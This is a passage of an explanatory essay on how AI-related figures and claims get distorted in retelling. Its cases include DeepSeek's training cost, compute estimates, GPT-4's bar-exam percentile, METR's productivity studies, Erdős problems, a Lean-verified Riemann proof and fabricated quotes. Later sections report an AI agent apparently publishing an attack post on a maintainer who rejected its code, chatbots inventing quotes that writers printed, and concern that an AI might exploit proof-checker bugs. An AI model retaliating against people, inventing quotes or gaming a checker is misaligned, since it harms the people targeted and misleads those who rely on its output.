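On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that works through a problem at length before answering. The company's first paper on R1 gave no training cost, so much of the press attached V3's $5.6 million to R1, or simply to "DeepSeek". On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, a record for one day.

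The cost figure can't by itself explain the fall in Nvidia's shares, because it had been public for a month without a comparable drop. The news in January was that R1, which anyone could try or download, roughly matched the quality of o1, a model OpenAI had announced only the previous September.

But the quality of DeepSeek's model alone wouldn't have hurt a chipmaker. If DeepSeek had needed as many chips as OpenAI to match o1, it would have been another large customer. Investors had reason to sell only if they expected AI companies to need less hardware, and the training cost was the most prominent evidence for that. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes this as the prevailing story of the week and the $6 million figure as its main headline.

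Surprise probably mattered too. Patel and colleagues point out that Google had released a reasoning model a month earlier that was cheaper to use than R1, and it caused no such frenzy. But unlike R1, Google's model came from a rich American company, had no startling training cost attached to it, and did not have public weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Most plausibly, R1's quality drew investors' attention and the cost figure gave them a reason to sell. It is impossible to tell from one event how much smaller the fall would have been if every article had reported what DeepSeek said the figure excluded. The figure was striking even with those exclusions stated. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose performance was comparable or worse, took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on better chips, 11 times as many as V3.

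The inference that cheap training meant companies would need fewer chips was weaker than the cost figure itself. Patel and colleagues argued at the time that companies put such savings into larger models, and that rental prices for Nvidia's chips were already rising. Later spending supports their argument. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

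### A correction that went wrong, and the $294,000 figure

Patel and colleagues published their analysis four days after the fall. They compared the $6 million to the price of one part in a product's bill of materials, and estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. Some news sites then presented the $1.6 billion as the model's real training cost. The phrase "True Training Cost" in the analysis's subtitle had made this mistake easy.

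The $1.6 billion was for an entire fleet of servers, so it should not all be counted as the cost of V3. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, research and answering users' questions as well as for training. Over a year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours, and the official figure for V3's training is 0.6 percent of that.

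By the formula for wear, training V3 used up about 5 percent of the value of its 2,048 chips, equal to the value of about 103 chips. GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, which is also 5 percent of the $800 million its hardware cost. A retelling that gives the cost of the hardware as the cost of the run can therefore inflate the figure about twentyfold, even when the hardware was used for nothing else.

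The correction contained smaller errors. Patel and colleagues described the $6 million as the cost of pre-training only, but pre-training accounted for $5.328 million and the total included the later stages. They also said the figure excluded the cost of owning the hardware, but it included some of that cost, because a rental price normally covers a share of the purchase, electricity and upkeep for the hours used.

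DeepSeek gave R1's own cost in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. The calculation again assumed $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Headlines reported that DeepSeek had trained R1 for $294,000. That sum covered only turning V3's base model into R1, and a developer starting from scratch would first need a base model. The official figures for V3 and R1 add up to about $5.9 million, excluding experiments and staff. The January reports that R1 cost about $6 million were therefore close to the total for both sets of training runs, although they had used V3's figure.

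The later figure also weakens an argument by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek left the amount of computation out of the first R1 paper because it would reveal how many chips the company had. If the *Nature* figures are right, the extra training used 512 chips and only 5 percent as many GPU-hours as training V3.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

DeepSeek told outsiders almost everything they needed to check its figure. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

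6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars by dividing by the number of operations a chip can do per hour and multiplying by the hourly price. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the calculation also needs a utilization rate, the share of the theoretical maximum speed that the chips achieve. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pre-training and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which would put the cost of training V3 between $2.6 million and $12.1 million. DeepSeek's figure is inside that range, but even for an outsider who knew the model's exact size and training data, the highest estimate would have been nearly five times the lowest.

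For most American frontier models, outsiders know neither the size nor the amount of training data, and have to infer them. Vladimir Nesov, in his reply to backslashN, showed how he had done this for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He worked backwards from what Anthropic charges customers and its likely profit margin to how large a model it could afford to run. That gave him about 650 billion active parameters. He assumed 120 tokens of training text for each of them:

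6 × 650 billion × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The number of parameters enters the calculation twice, because the amount of training text also depends on it. If someone guesses that a model has twice as many parameters as it does, their estimate of its training computation will be four times too high.

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, and repeated McCandlish's figure of under 10²⁶ operations for most of the year's models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributed the models' gains mainly to better algorithms. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. He added that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, generated data and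 reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it.

After the disclosure, Nesov revised his guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of his earlier figure. But the new limit of 10²⁶ operations doesn't show which of his assumptions had been wrong. A model with 650 billion parameters would also stay under the limit if it trained on fewer than 40 tokens per parameter, and so would one with 370 billion parameters and 120 tokens per parameter. Nesov chose a combination that also fitted his ideas about Anthropic's prices and hardware.

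Secrecy makes such errors hard to correct, because outsiders can't check an estimate, and others who use similar assumptions will seem to confirm it. Kaplan's correction gave a ceiling for "most" models without listing them, so readers can't use it to check past estimates one by one. Anthropic also had a reason to publicize low figures for its own models. It had been asking since June for laws to cover large developers at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, and low figures support that request.

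Retellings of the statement soon varied. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) kept the qualifier "most Claude models released in 2026". Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reported the claim accurately but then concluded that the world had long overestimated "what the biggest models cost to train". That conclusion extends a statement about one company's models to the whole industry and treats a claim about computation as a claim about money.

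Anthropic would be expensive to copy even with small training runs. With the chips, prices and utilization that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $120 million to $560 million. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) reports that the company's computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

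Other researchers also build on outside estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, an institute that studies AI risk, combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with test scores. It concludes that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls 16- to 60-fold a year, compared with about threefold in an earlier study of pre-training. This rate would be unaffected if the estimates for all models were too high by the same factor, but if they were too high mainly for recent models, true progress would be faster than calculated.

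### Who can build frontier AI, and whether compute limits can work

Readers who take $5.6 million as the full cost of a frontier model will think that thousands of companies, universities and criminal groups could build one. They will overestimate the danger from small newcomers and see chip controls as pointless. Anyone who thinks V3 cost $1.6 billion will make the opposite mistake and assume that only giant companies and governments need watching.

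The right figure depends on what a developer already has. DeepSeek needed experiments to invent V3's methods, and it left their cost out of its total. A competitor who has read the report can skip many of those experiments, and Denain and Wu note that copying a frontier result could cost a fraction of the original. The cost of the final run may therefore be a better estimate of what that competitor would spend than the cost of the whole research programme. Anyone who only wants to use or adapt V3 can download it without paying for pre-training.

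*Rethinking LLM Advancement* infers from V3 that export controls cannot completely stop other countries from developing near-frontier models. This holds despite all of DeepSeek's exclusions, because V3's official training ran on chips designed to comply with the controls. It doesn't follow that the controls had no effect. The paper also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was never the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

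Overestimates of training compute make legal limits look stronger than they are. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model, according to 机器之心. A legislator who believed that every leading Claude model exceeded this threshold would expect the laws to cover them all, but by Kaplan's account most of the 2026 models fall below it. V3 used about one-thirtieth of that amount. The rules also often leave out the computation used for generated data and reasoning training, which can be substantial. Epoch AI explains that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely on these other methods too.

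The correction can also mislead people into thinking that limits on computing are useless. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that newer methods cut the requirement to a third. If both guesses are right, secretly training a model to match it would still take about 10²⁶ operations, roughly 30 times as many as V3 took.

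## Test scores and study percentages quoted without their conditions

A headline score is a single test result or study percentage that people quote as a summary of what AI can do. Common examples are exam results, failure rates and survey percentages about the risk of human extinction. To interpret one, a reader needs to know the task, the comparison group, the rule for scoring a success, who ran the test and the date. For a percentage, the reader also needs the denominator, the total it is a share of. The invented columnist who didn't mention the ten tries left out the scoring rule. In the real cases below, writers mostly copied the number correctly but left out a condition, which sometimes made AI look better than it was and sometimes worse.

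### GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers, with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the figure widely.

Martínez (2024) tried to trace the percentile to its source in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. OpenAI's technical report listed sources for its exam percentiles, but none covered the bar exam. The researchers who had run the test for OpenAI mentioned the percentile only in a footnote to a draft paper. They had used "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration", which put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile.

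The organization that writes the Uniform Bar Exam publishes no percentiles. The best-known charts come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for a similar exam of its own. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 out of 400, close to GPT-4's 298, at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are repeating it after failing in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeaters. The median score on the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July.

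Martínez therefore compared the same score with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows come from a statistical model. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution and inferred their spread from the pass rate in New York. In this model, 62 percent of first-time takers score below GPT-4, and 31 percent score below 270, the most common pass mark. The share of successful candidates who score below GPT-4 is then:

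(62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) ≈ 45 percent

His abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th. The 48th is the model's result for a score of 300, so the figure may come from rounding GPT-4's score to 300. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test reject his conclusion.

The right comparison group depends on the question. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as favouring first-time takers in general, or people who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. No percentile is needed to judge whether GPT-4 would have qualified, because its score of 298 is comfortably above the 270 threshold. GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5, which had scored at the 2nd percentile of first-time takers, by 60 percentile points even on this less flattering comparison.

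The essay scores, which count for half the exam, are also open to doubt. The graders were lawyers without training in bar exam grading. Instead of using the official rubric, they compared GPT-4's essays with Maryland sample answers whose own marks are unknown. At first, they also knew which essays GPT-4 had written.

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score almost exactly, with 75.6 percent correct compared with the original 75.7. But the score depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent right when he simply asked it to answer each question, and 79.5 percent when he told it about the exam and included worked examples. Among first-time takers, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles. That 23-point gap is larger than the 16-point change in GPT-4's percentile when it is compared with first-time takers instead of February takers on the same half of the exam.

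The percentile overstated GPT-4's standing among law graduates, and a high exam score is weak evidence of ability to do legal work. The exam tests general principles rather than the law of any one state, and legal practice doesn't involve answering multiple-choice questions. But Martínez's correction, like the original claim, applies to a model from March 2023, so someone who cites it now to show that AI is mediocre at law is using a figure more than three years out of date.

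### "95 percent of AI pilots fail"

A widely quoted percentage from 2025 made AI look worse than the underlying data did. Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, a *Fortune* article published on 18 August, that 95 percent of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. A pilot is a trial that a company runs before deciding whether to adopt a tool. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by MIT NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab.

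The podcast host Wiblin (2026) went back to the report and found that the headline had the wrong denominator. The relevant figures cover AI tools built or bought for a specific business task. Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, a summary of the report, lists the same ones. Of all the organizations, 60 percent had looked into such tools, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had put a tool into regular use. The success rate among those that tried is:

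5 ÷ 20 = 25 percent

The other 80 percent of organizations did not run a pilot, so they cannot be counted as failed pilots. According to the Rossman Partners summary, more than 80 percent of organizations piloted general chatbots such as ChatGPT and about 40 percent adopted them, or roughly half of those that ran a pilot.

Wiblin mainly blames journalists for the error, but MIT NANDA made it first. The report's executive summary states that "95% of organizations are getting zero return", which has the right denominator. Another sentence, quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), has the wrong one: "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value". Estrada's headline is a fair paraphrase of that sentence. A reporter could have caught the mistake only by comparing the text with the report's chart.

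The definition of success was strict. According to Wiblin, a project had to have a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, and the report doesn't define either word. A project that broke even counted as a failure, as did one on course to make money the following year. Many of the "failing" projects may have had no measurable effect on profit yet, though the word suggests that companies were abandoning them.

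The sample was also small. *Fortune*, as quoted in beSpacific's *MIT report*, described 150 interviews with leaders and a survey of 350 employees, but Wiblin found only 52 interviews and 153 survey responses in the report. If the 5 percent comes from the interviews, as he infers, it represents about three organizations, and the 20 percent represents about ten. Even in a random sample, three successes in ten pilots would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The corrected figure of a quarter is therefore a better reading of the report but not a reliable estimate of how often AI pilots succeed.

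Few people could check any of this when the story spread, because the link to the report led to a form where readers had to give their details and ask for a copy.

MIT NANDA's own position was less bleak than the headline. In Rossman Partners' summary, success depends on a company's approach rather than the model's quality, and the failures come from brittle workflows and tools that don't learn from context. According to Fortune (2025), the report also found that workers at more than 90 percent of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40 percent of the companies had official subscriptions.

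MIT NANDA left this use out of its success rate because such tools mainly raise individual productivity rather than company profits. Wiblin finds the distinction unconvincing, since more productive staff should allow a well-run company to earn more. Some evidence supports the distinction, however. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. The tools made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, code review became a bottleneck because reviewers took longer and sent more changes back.

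Wiblin also points out that all four of the report's authors work on AI agents, which the report recommends as the remedy. That gave them a reason to emphasize the failure of existing tools, though it doesn't prove they misread their data.

Technology shares fell in the week of the headline. Fortune (2025), which had published the misleading headline three days earlier, attributed the fall to the MIT report and to remarks by Sam Altman, and said investors had misread both. As with Nvidia's fall in January, nobody can say how much a single number contributed.

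### The 19 percent slowdown

The companies in the MIT report had tried models from 2024, and readers were still citing the result long after better models came out. The same happened to a much stronger study by METR, the nonprofit that later assessed Anthropic's pace of development.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who maintain large public software projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average and listed 246 real tasks that needed doing, each about two hours long. A virtual coin flip then decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Those who could mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The study measured:

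change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Using AI increased the time the programmers took by 19 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent, respectively. Becker and colleagues stressed that the result did not mean AI was useless in other settings, or that future models wouldn't speed up the same programmers.

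METR (2025) expected readers to overgeneralize. Its staff considered leading with the gap between what the programmers believed and what the study measured, which was statistically firmer than the slowdown and more likely to hold elsewhere, but they decided that this would play down a real effect. Since many people would see only the main chart, they fitted as many conditions as they could into its title and subtitle, including the programmers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of tasks.

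A year later the figure was still circulating as news. On 24 July 2026 Sina ran the headline *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), which says that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19 percent but does not mention that the tools were from early 2025.

By then METR had published an update on a second experiment, which it had started in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published in February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained why they no longer trusted this method. Many programmers now refused to work without AI, even for pay, which METR had also cut from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks because a coin toss might require them to do those tasks without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20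 without it.

The missing tasks were the ones where AI would have helped most, so the experiment probably understates the benefit. METR (2026) measured an 18 percent fall in completion time for the returning programmers, but the interval ran from a 38 percent fall to a 9 percent rise. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

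Retellings of the update erred in both directions. According to *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a post on a software blog, people were soon claiming that METR had found an 18 percent productivity boost. They left out the wide interval around the estimate and METR's warning about the data. They also misread the number, which was a reduction in time per task. A programmer whose tasks each take 18 percent less time can finish about 22 percent more of them in an hour (1 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.22).

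*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, made the opposite mistake. It describes the estimate for the original programmers as "essentially unchanged", although it had moved from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster. The reviewers seem to have read the new figure as a slowdown because METR reported it as "a speedup of -18%", and a negative speed-up would ordinarily be a slowdown.

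METR has published several related results since, and none of them repeats the original comparison cleanly:

| Data from | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 experienced programmers | AI allowed or forbidden | 19% more time |
| August 2025 onwards | 10 of the same programmers | AI allowed or forbidden | 18% less time |
| August 2025 onwards | 47 new programmers | AI allowed or forbidden | 4% less time |
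| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Their own estimates | Median 3 times the speed |
| Published November 2026 | Participants in a pilot study | Newer or older AI model | 1.8 times the speed |

The survey figure is the largest and the least trustworthy. METR (2026) expected people to overstate their gains, as the programmers in the first study had done, by about 40 percentage points. When METR asked about the value of people's work instead of its speed, the median reported gains were only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier overstatement, reported the lowest gains in value of any group.

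METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a more rigorous pilot, compared two AI models. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with its older Opus 4.6. The newer model helped more, but the study can't show whether AI speeds people up because no group worked without AI.

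METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic measures the company's progress, not the time a person needs for a task. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories.

The 19 percent slowdown is still a good estimate for experienced programmers working on their own large projects with the AI tools of early 2025. It is probably wrong as a claim about programming with AI at the end of 2026, when the tools are more likely to speed programmers up than slow them down.

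### The Erdős problems

Readers had to trust METR's measurements because few could repeat them, whereas anyone with the right skills can check a mathematical proof. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists more than a thousand of them as open or solved.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, calling this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom did not know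 of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

Even the correction changed slightly on its way. The Decoder quoted Bloom as calling the statements "a dramatic misinterpretation", which is a milder charge.

The episode showed that an executive had described a result carelessly. It did not support Olson's (2025) conclusion, in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". Nor did it show that GPT-5 had tried to prove the ten statements and failed, and finding forgotten solutions that a specialist had missed is a useful ability in itself.

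Another false alarm followed at Christmas. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto, a student, and his friend Liam Price believed an AI model had solved problem 333. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. On 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. The same month a team led by Google DeepMind published four new solutions and separately counted nine old ones that its AI had found in the literature.

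Anyone who concluded from the October embarrassment that AI could not do original mathematics was wrong within three months and badly wrong by May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known 1946 conjecture about distances between points on a plane. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper, and one of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a top journal "without any hesitation".

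The top score in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), 3 percent, looks like a near-total failure when it is quoted without its conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI models on 68 open Erdős problems, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two. Bloom had picked the 68 from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and each model could spend at most $300 on a problem.

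### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. But Alpöge had published his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines such a formal proof as one "exhaustively checked" down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

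"Checked in Lean" can also be quoted without its conditions. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explained what people need to test before relying on the phrase. One danger is that the code proves the wrong statement. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

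In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

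Volunteers ran all the tests on Alpöge's proof in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) explains that the statement of the hypothesis came from Lean's standard library, where experts had already vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the library's version of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs then checked the proof.

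The number of programs matters because a checker can have faults too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had uncovered several bugs in Lean's checkers that year, and that people worried an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. So he had built a checker with a mathematical proof of its own reliability, and it accepted Alpöge's code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four checks of his own on all 175,187 files, found no errors and published the scripts so others could repeat the checks.

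### How much a false alarm should count

After the Erdős episode, a reader had good reason to be more sceptical of the next announcement about AI and mathematics. How much this should affect the final judgment depends on what other evidence is available. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if it is false. The odds of the claim change accordingly:

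odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose one reader starts with a 20 percent probability that an announced AI proof is correct. Another remembers October 2025 and starts with 2 percent. Assume that a company's announcement is three times as likely for a correct proof as for a faulty one, and a passed set of independent checks 10,000 times as likely. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact size:

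| Reader | Before | After the announcement alone | After the checks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 20% | 43% | 99.96% |
| Sceptical | 2% | 6% | 99.5% |

When the two readers have only an announcement to go on, they still disagree widely, mostly because of the memory of the false alarm. Once the proof has passed the checks, that memory hardly matters. A false alarm is therefore weak evidence against a later claim that outsiders can check, and it is sensible to wait for the checks.

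The checks have to cover novelty, which the October claim got wrong and Lean cannot test. A formal proof of problem 333 would have passed every check even though Erdős himself had solved the problem nearly half a century earlier. For lesser-known problems, somebody has to search the literature, as Barreto asked his fellow users to do after his mistake. This was hardly a concern for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians would not have overlooked a solution to their most famous open problem.

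Lean also cannot show who found a proof. The statement on the Lean community blog certifies the theorem and congratulates Alpöge, without mentioning Claude. Anyone with a large enough computer can now confirm that the hypothesis is true. Claude's share of the work matters more for judging what AI can do, but the evidence for it is still the account of a mathematician employed by the company that makes Claude.

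## Misattributed quotes, and hypothetical events reported as real

People who can't examine an AI system themselves often judge it by what others say about it. Misattribution means crediting a person or group with words or a view they did not express in that form. It can start when a satirist invents a quote, when a chatbot generates one that a writer prints without checking, or when an editor cuts a real quote until it means something else. A speaker may also describe a hypothetical event as though it had happened, and others then repeat it as news.

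### A satirical quote about water

In mid-2026, social media users were angry with Amazon founder Jeff Bezos over a statement about data centres' water use. He had supposedly said that "the intelligence that will save us" must sometimes come before human biology, which only "slows us down". In *No, Jeff Bezos did not say water should be prioritised for AI*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Atkinson (2026) traced the words to an Instagram account named BPD News.

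The account is labelled a "Satirical Page Meant for Humor", but its profile picture closely resembles the BBC's logo. As users copied the quote, they dropped the satire label and added a location. One Facebook user wrote that Bezos made the statement at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. He did speak there on 17 June, which made the story easier to believe. Two days later, the Indian news outlet ThePrint included the fake quote in an article about his speech. An Australian Instagram user paraphrased the quote, telling viewers that Bezos wanted data centres to come before humans.

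According to Atkinson, Bezos talked in Paris about space exploration and his rocket company, and said he expected AI to create jobs rather than replace workers. The recording proves only that he didn't say the quoted words at that event. The parody account is stronger evidence because it explains where the quote came from.

BPD News would be about as likely to invent the line whether or not Bezos believes it, so reading it shouldn't change anyone's opinion of him. The dispute behind the joke is real, though. Amazon requested more water in Aragon, regardless of what Bezos did or didn't say in Paris.

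### Quotes that chatbots made up

Unlike a satirist, who knows the quote is false, a writer who uses a chatbot for research can print a false quote that nobody decided to invent.

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used library of Python code. He had rejected a contribution from an AI agent, and a post attacking him had then appeared on a blog in the agent's name. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the quotes Ars Technica attributed to him did not exist. In one, he supposedly warned that inaccurate content can become "part of a persistent public record". His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, so he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and generated plausible quotes instead.

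Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the story two days later and confirmed that an AI tool had produced the quotes. The site had found no other cases in its recent work. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site dismissed its senior AI reporter. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, names ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code as the systems involved. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated".

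The event behind the story was uncertain too. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* pointed out that a human might have written the attack while pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters whether a person prompted the agent, because one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people. But it does matter for judging how AI systems behave, because retaliation ordered by an agent's owner is mainly evidence about the owner rather than the agent.

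In March 2026, a similar case involved a much more senior journalist, Peter Vandermeersch, who had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish division of its publisher, Mediahuis. *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, recounts how the freelancer Menno van den Bos found that Vandermeersch had attributed invented quotes to eight commentators, academics and journalists. Fifteen of the 53 posts on his newsletter contained fabricated quotes. Mediahuis suspended him.

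Vandermeersch said he had used AI tools to summarize reports and had trusted the summaries. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases. The article's author, who was one of the eight, objects that this would also have been wrong, because there was no original statement to paraphrase. Readers had no way of knowing that he had worked from AI summaries.

More editing doesn't necessarily prevent false quotes. Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on what people believe, came out in May 2026. Within a week, the *New York Times* reported that it contained quotes made up by AI. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, counts 26 quotes that did not hold up, including one from the journalist Kara Swisher. The book had gone through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Editors caught obvious errors,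 such as dead links and false reference numbers, but missed some that read smoothly. Rosenbaum also says the AI "fixed" some quotes while he used it to refine the text, so a writer who starts with a genuine quote can still end up with a false one.

In the same article, Rosenbaum asks ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and prints the reply as a quote from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". A hurried reader could easily repeat the chatbot's answer as OpenAI's view, though it is not a company statement.

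The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has found many false quotes attributed to its staff. EFF reports that one journalist used the same invented quote from its employee Corynne McSherry in three articles. When the group complained, he blamed AI tools he had used for research. In the most extreme case, the *Arabian Post* quoted Linh Nguyen, whom it described as a privacy advocate at EFF. Nobody at EFF remembers anyone by that name, and the group could find no such person working in digital privacy. A false quote from a nonexistent person may go uncorrected for longer than one from a real person like McSherry, who could deny hers as soon as she saw it.

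The invented words are often close to what the person might have said. Nguyen was falsely quoted as saying that neighbourhood monitoring apps can be useful but may lead to mistaken identifications, which is an unremarkable view. Such a quote may give readers a roughly correct idea of an organization's views. But a chatbot can produce an expert's endorsement whether or not the expert agrees, so the quote adds no support to the claim it accompanies. An invented quote can also be badly wrong, as when another site credited McSherry with a statement that contradicts her employer's position.

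These cases don't show how common the problem is. Most came to light because someone noticed their own name or became suspicious. Vandermeersch's rate of 28 percent describes one writer, whom van den Bos investigated because of such suspicion.

### Matt Clifford's two years

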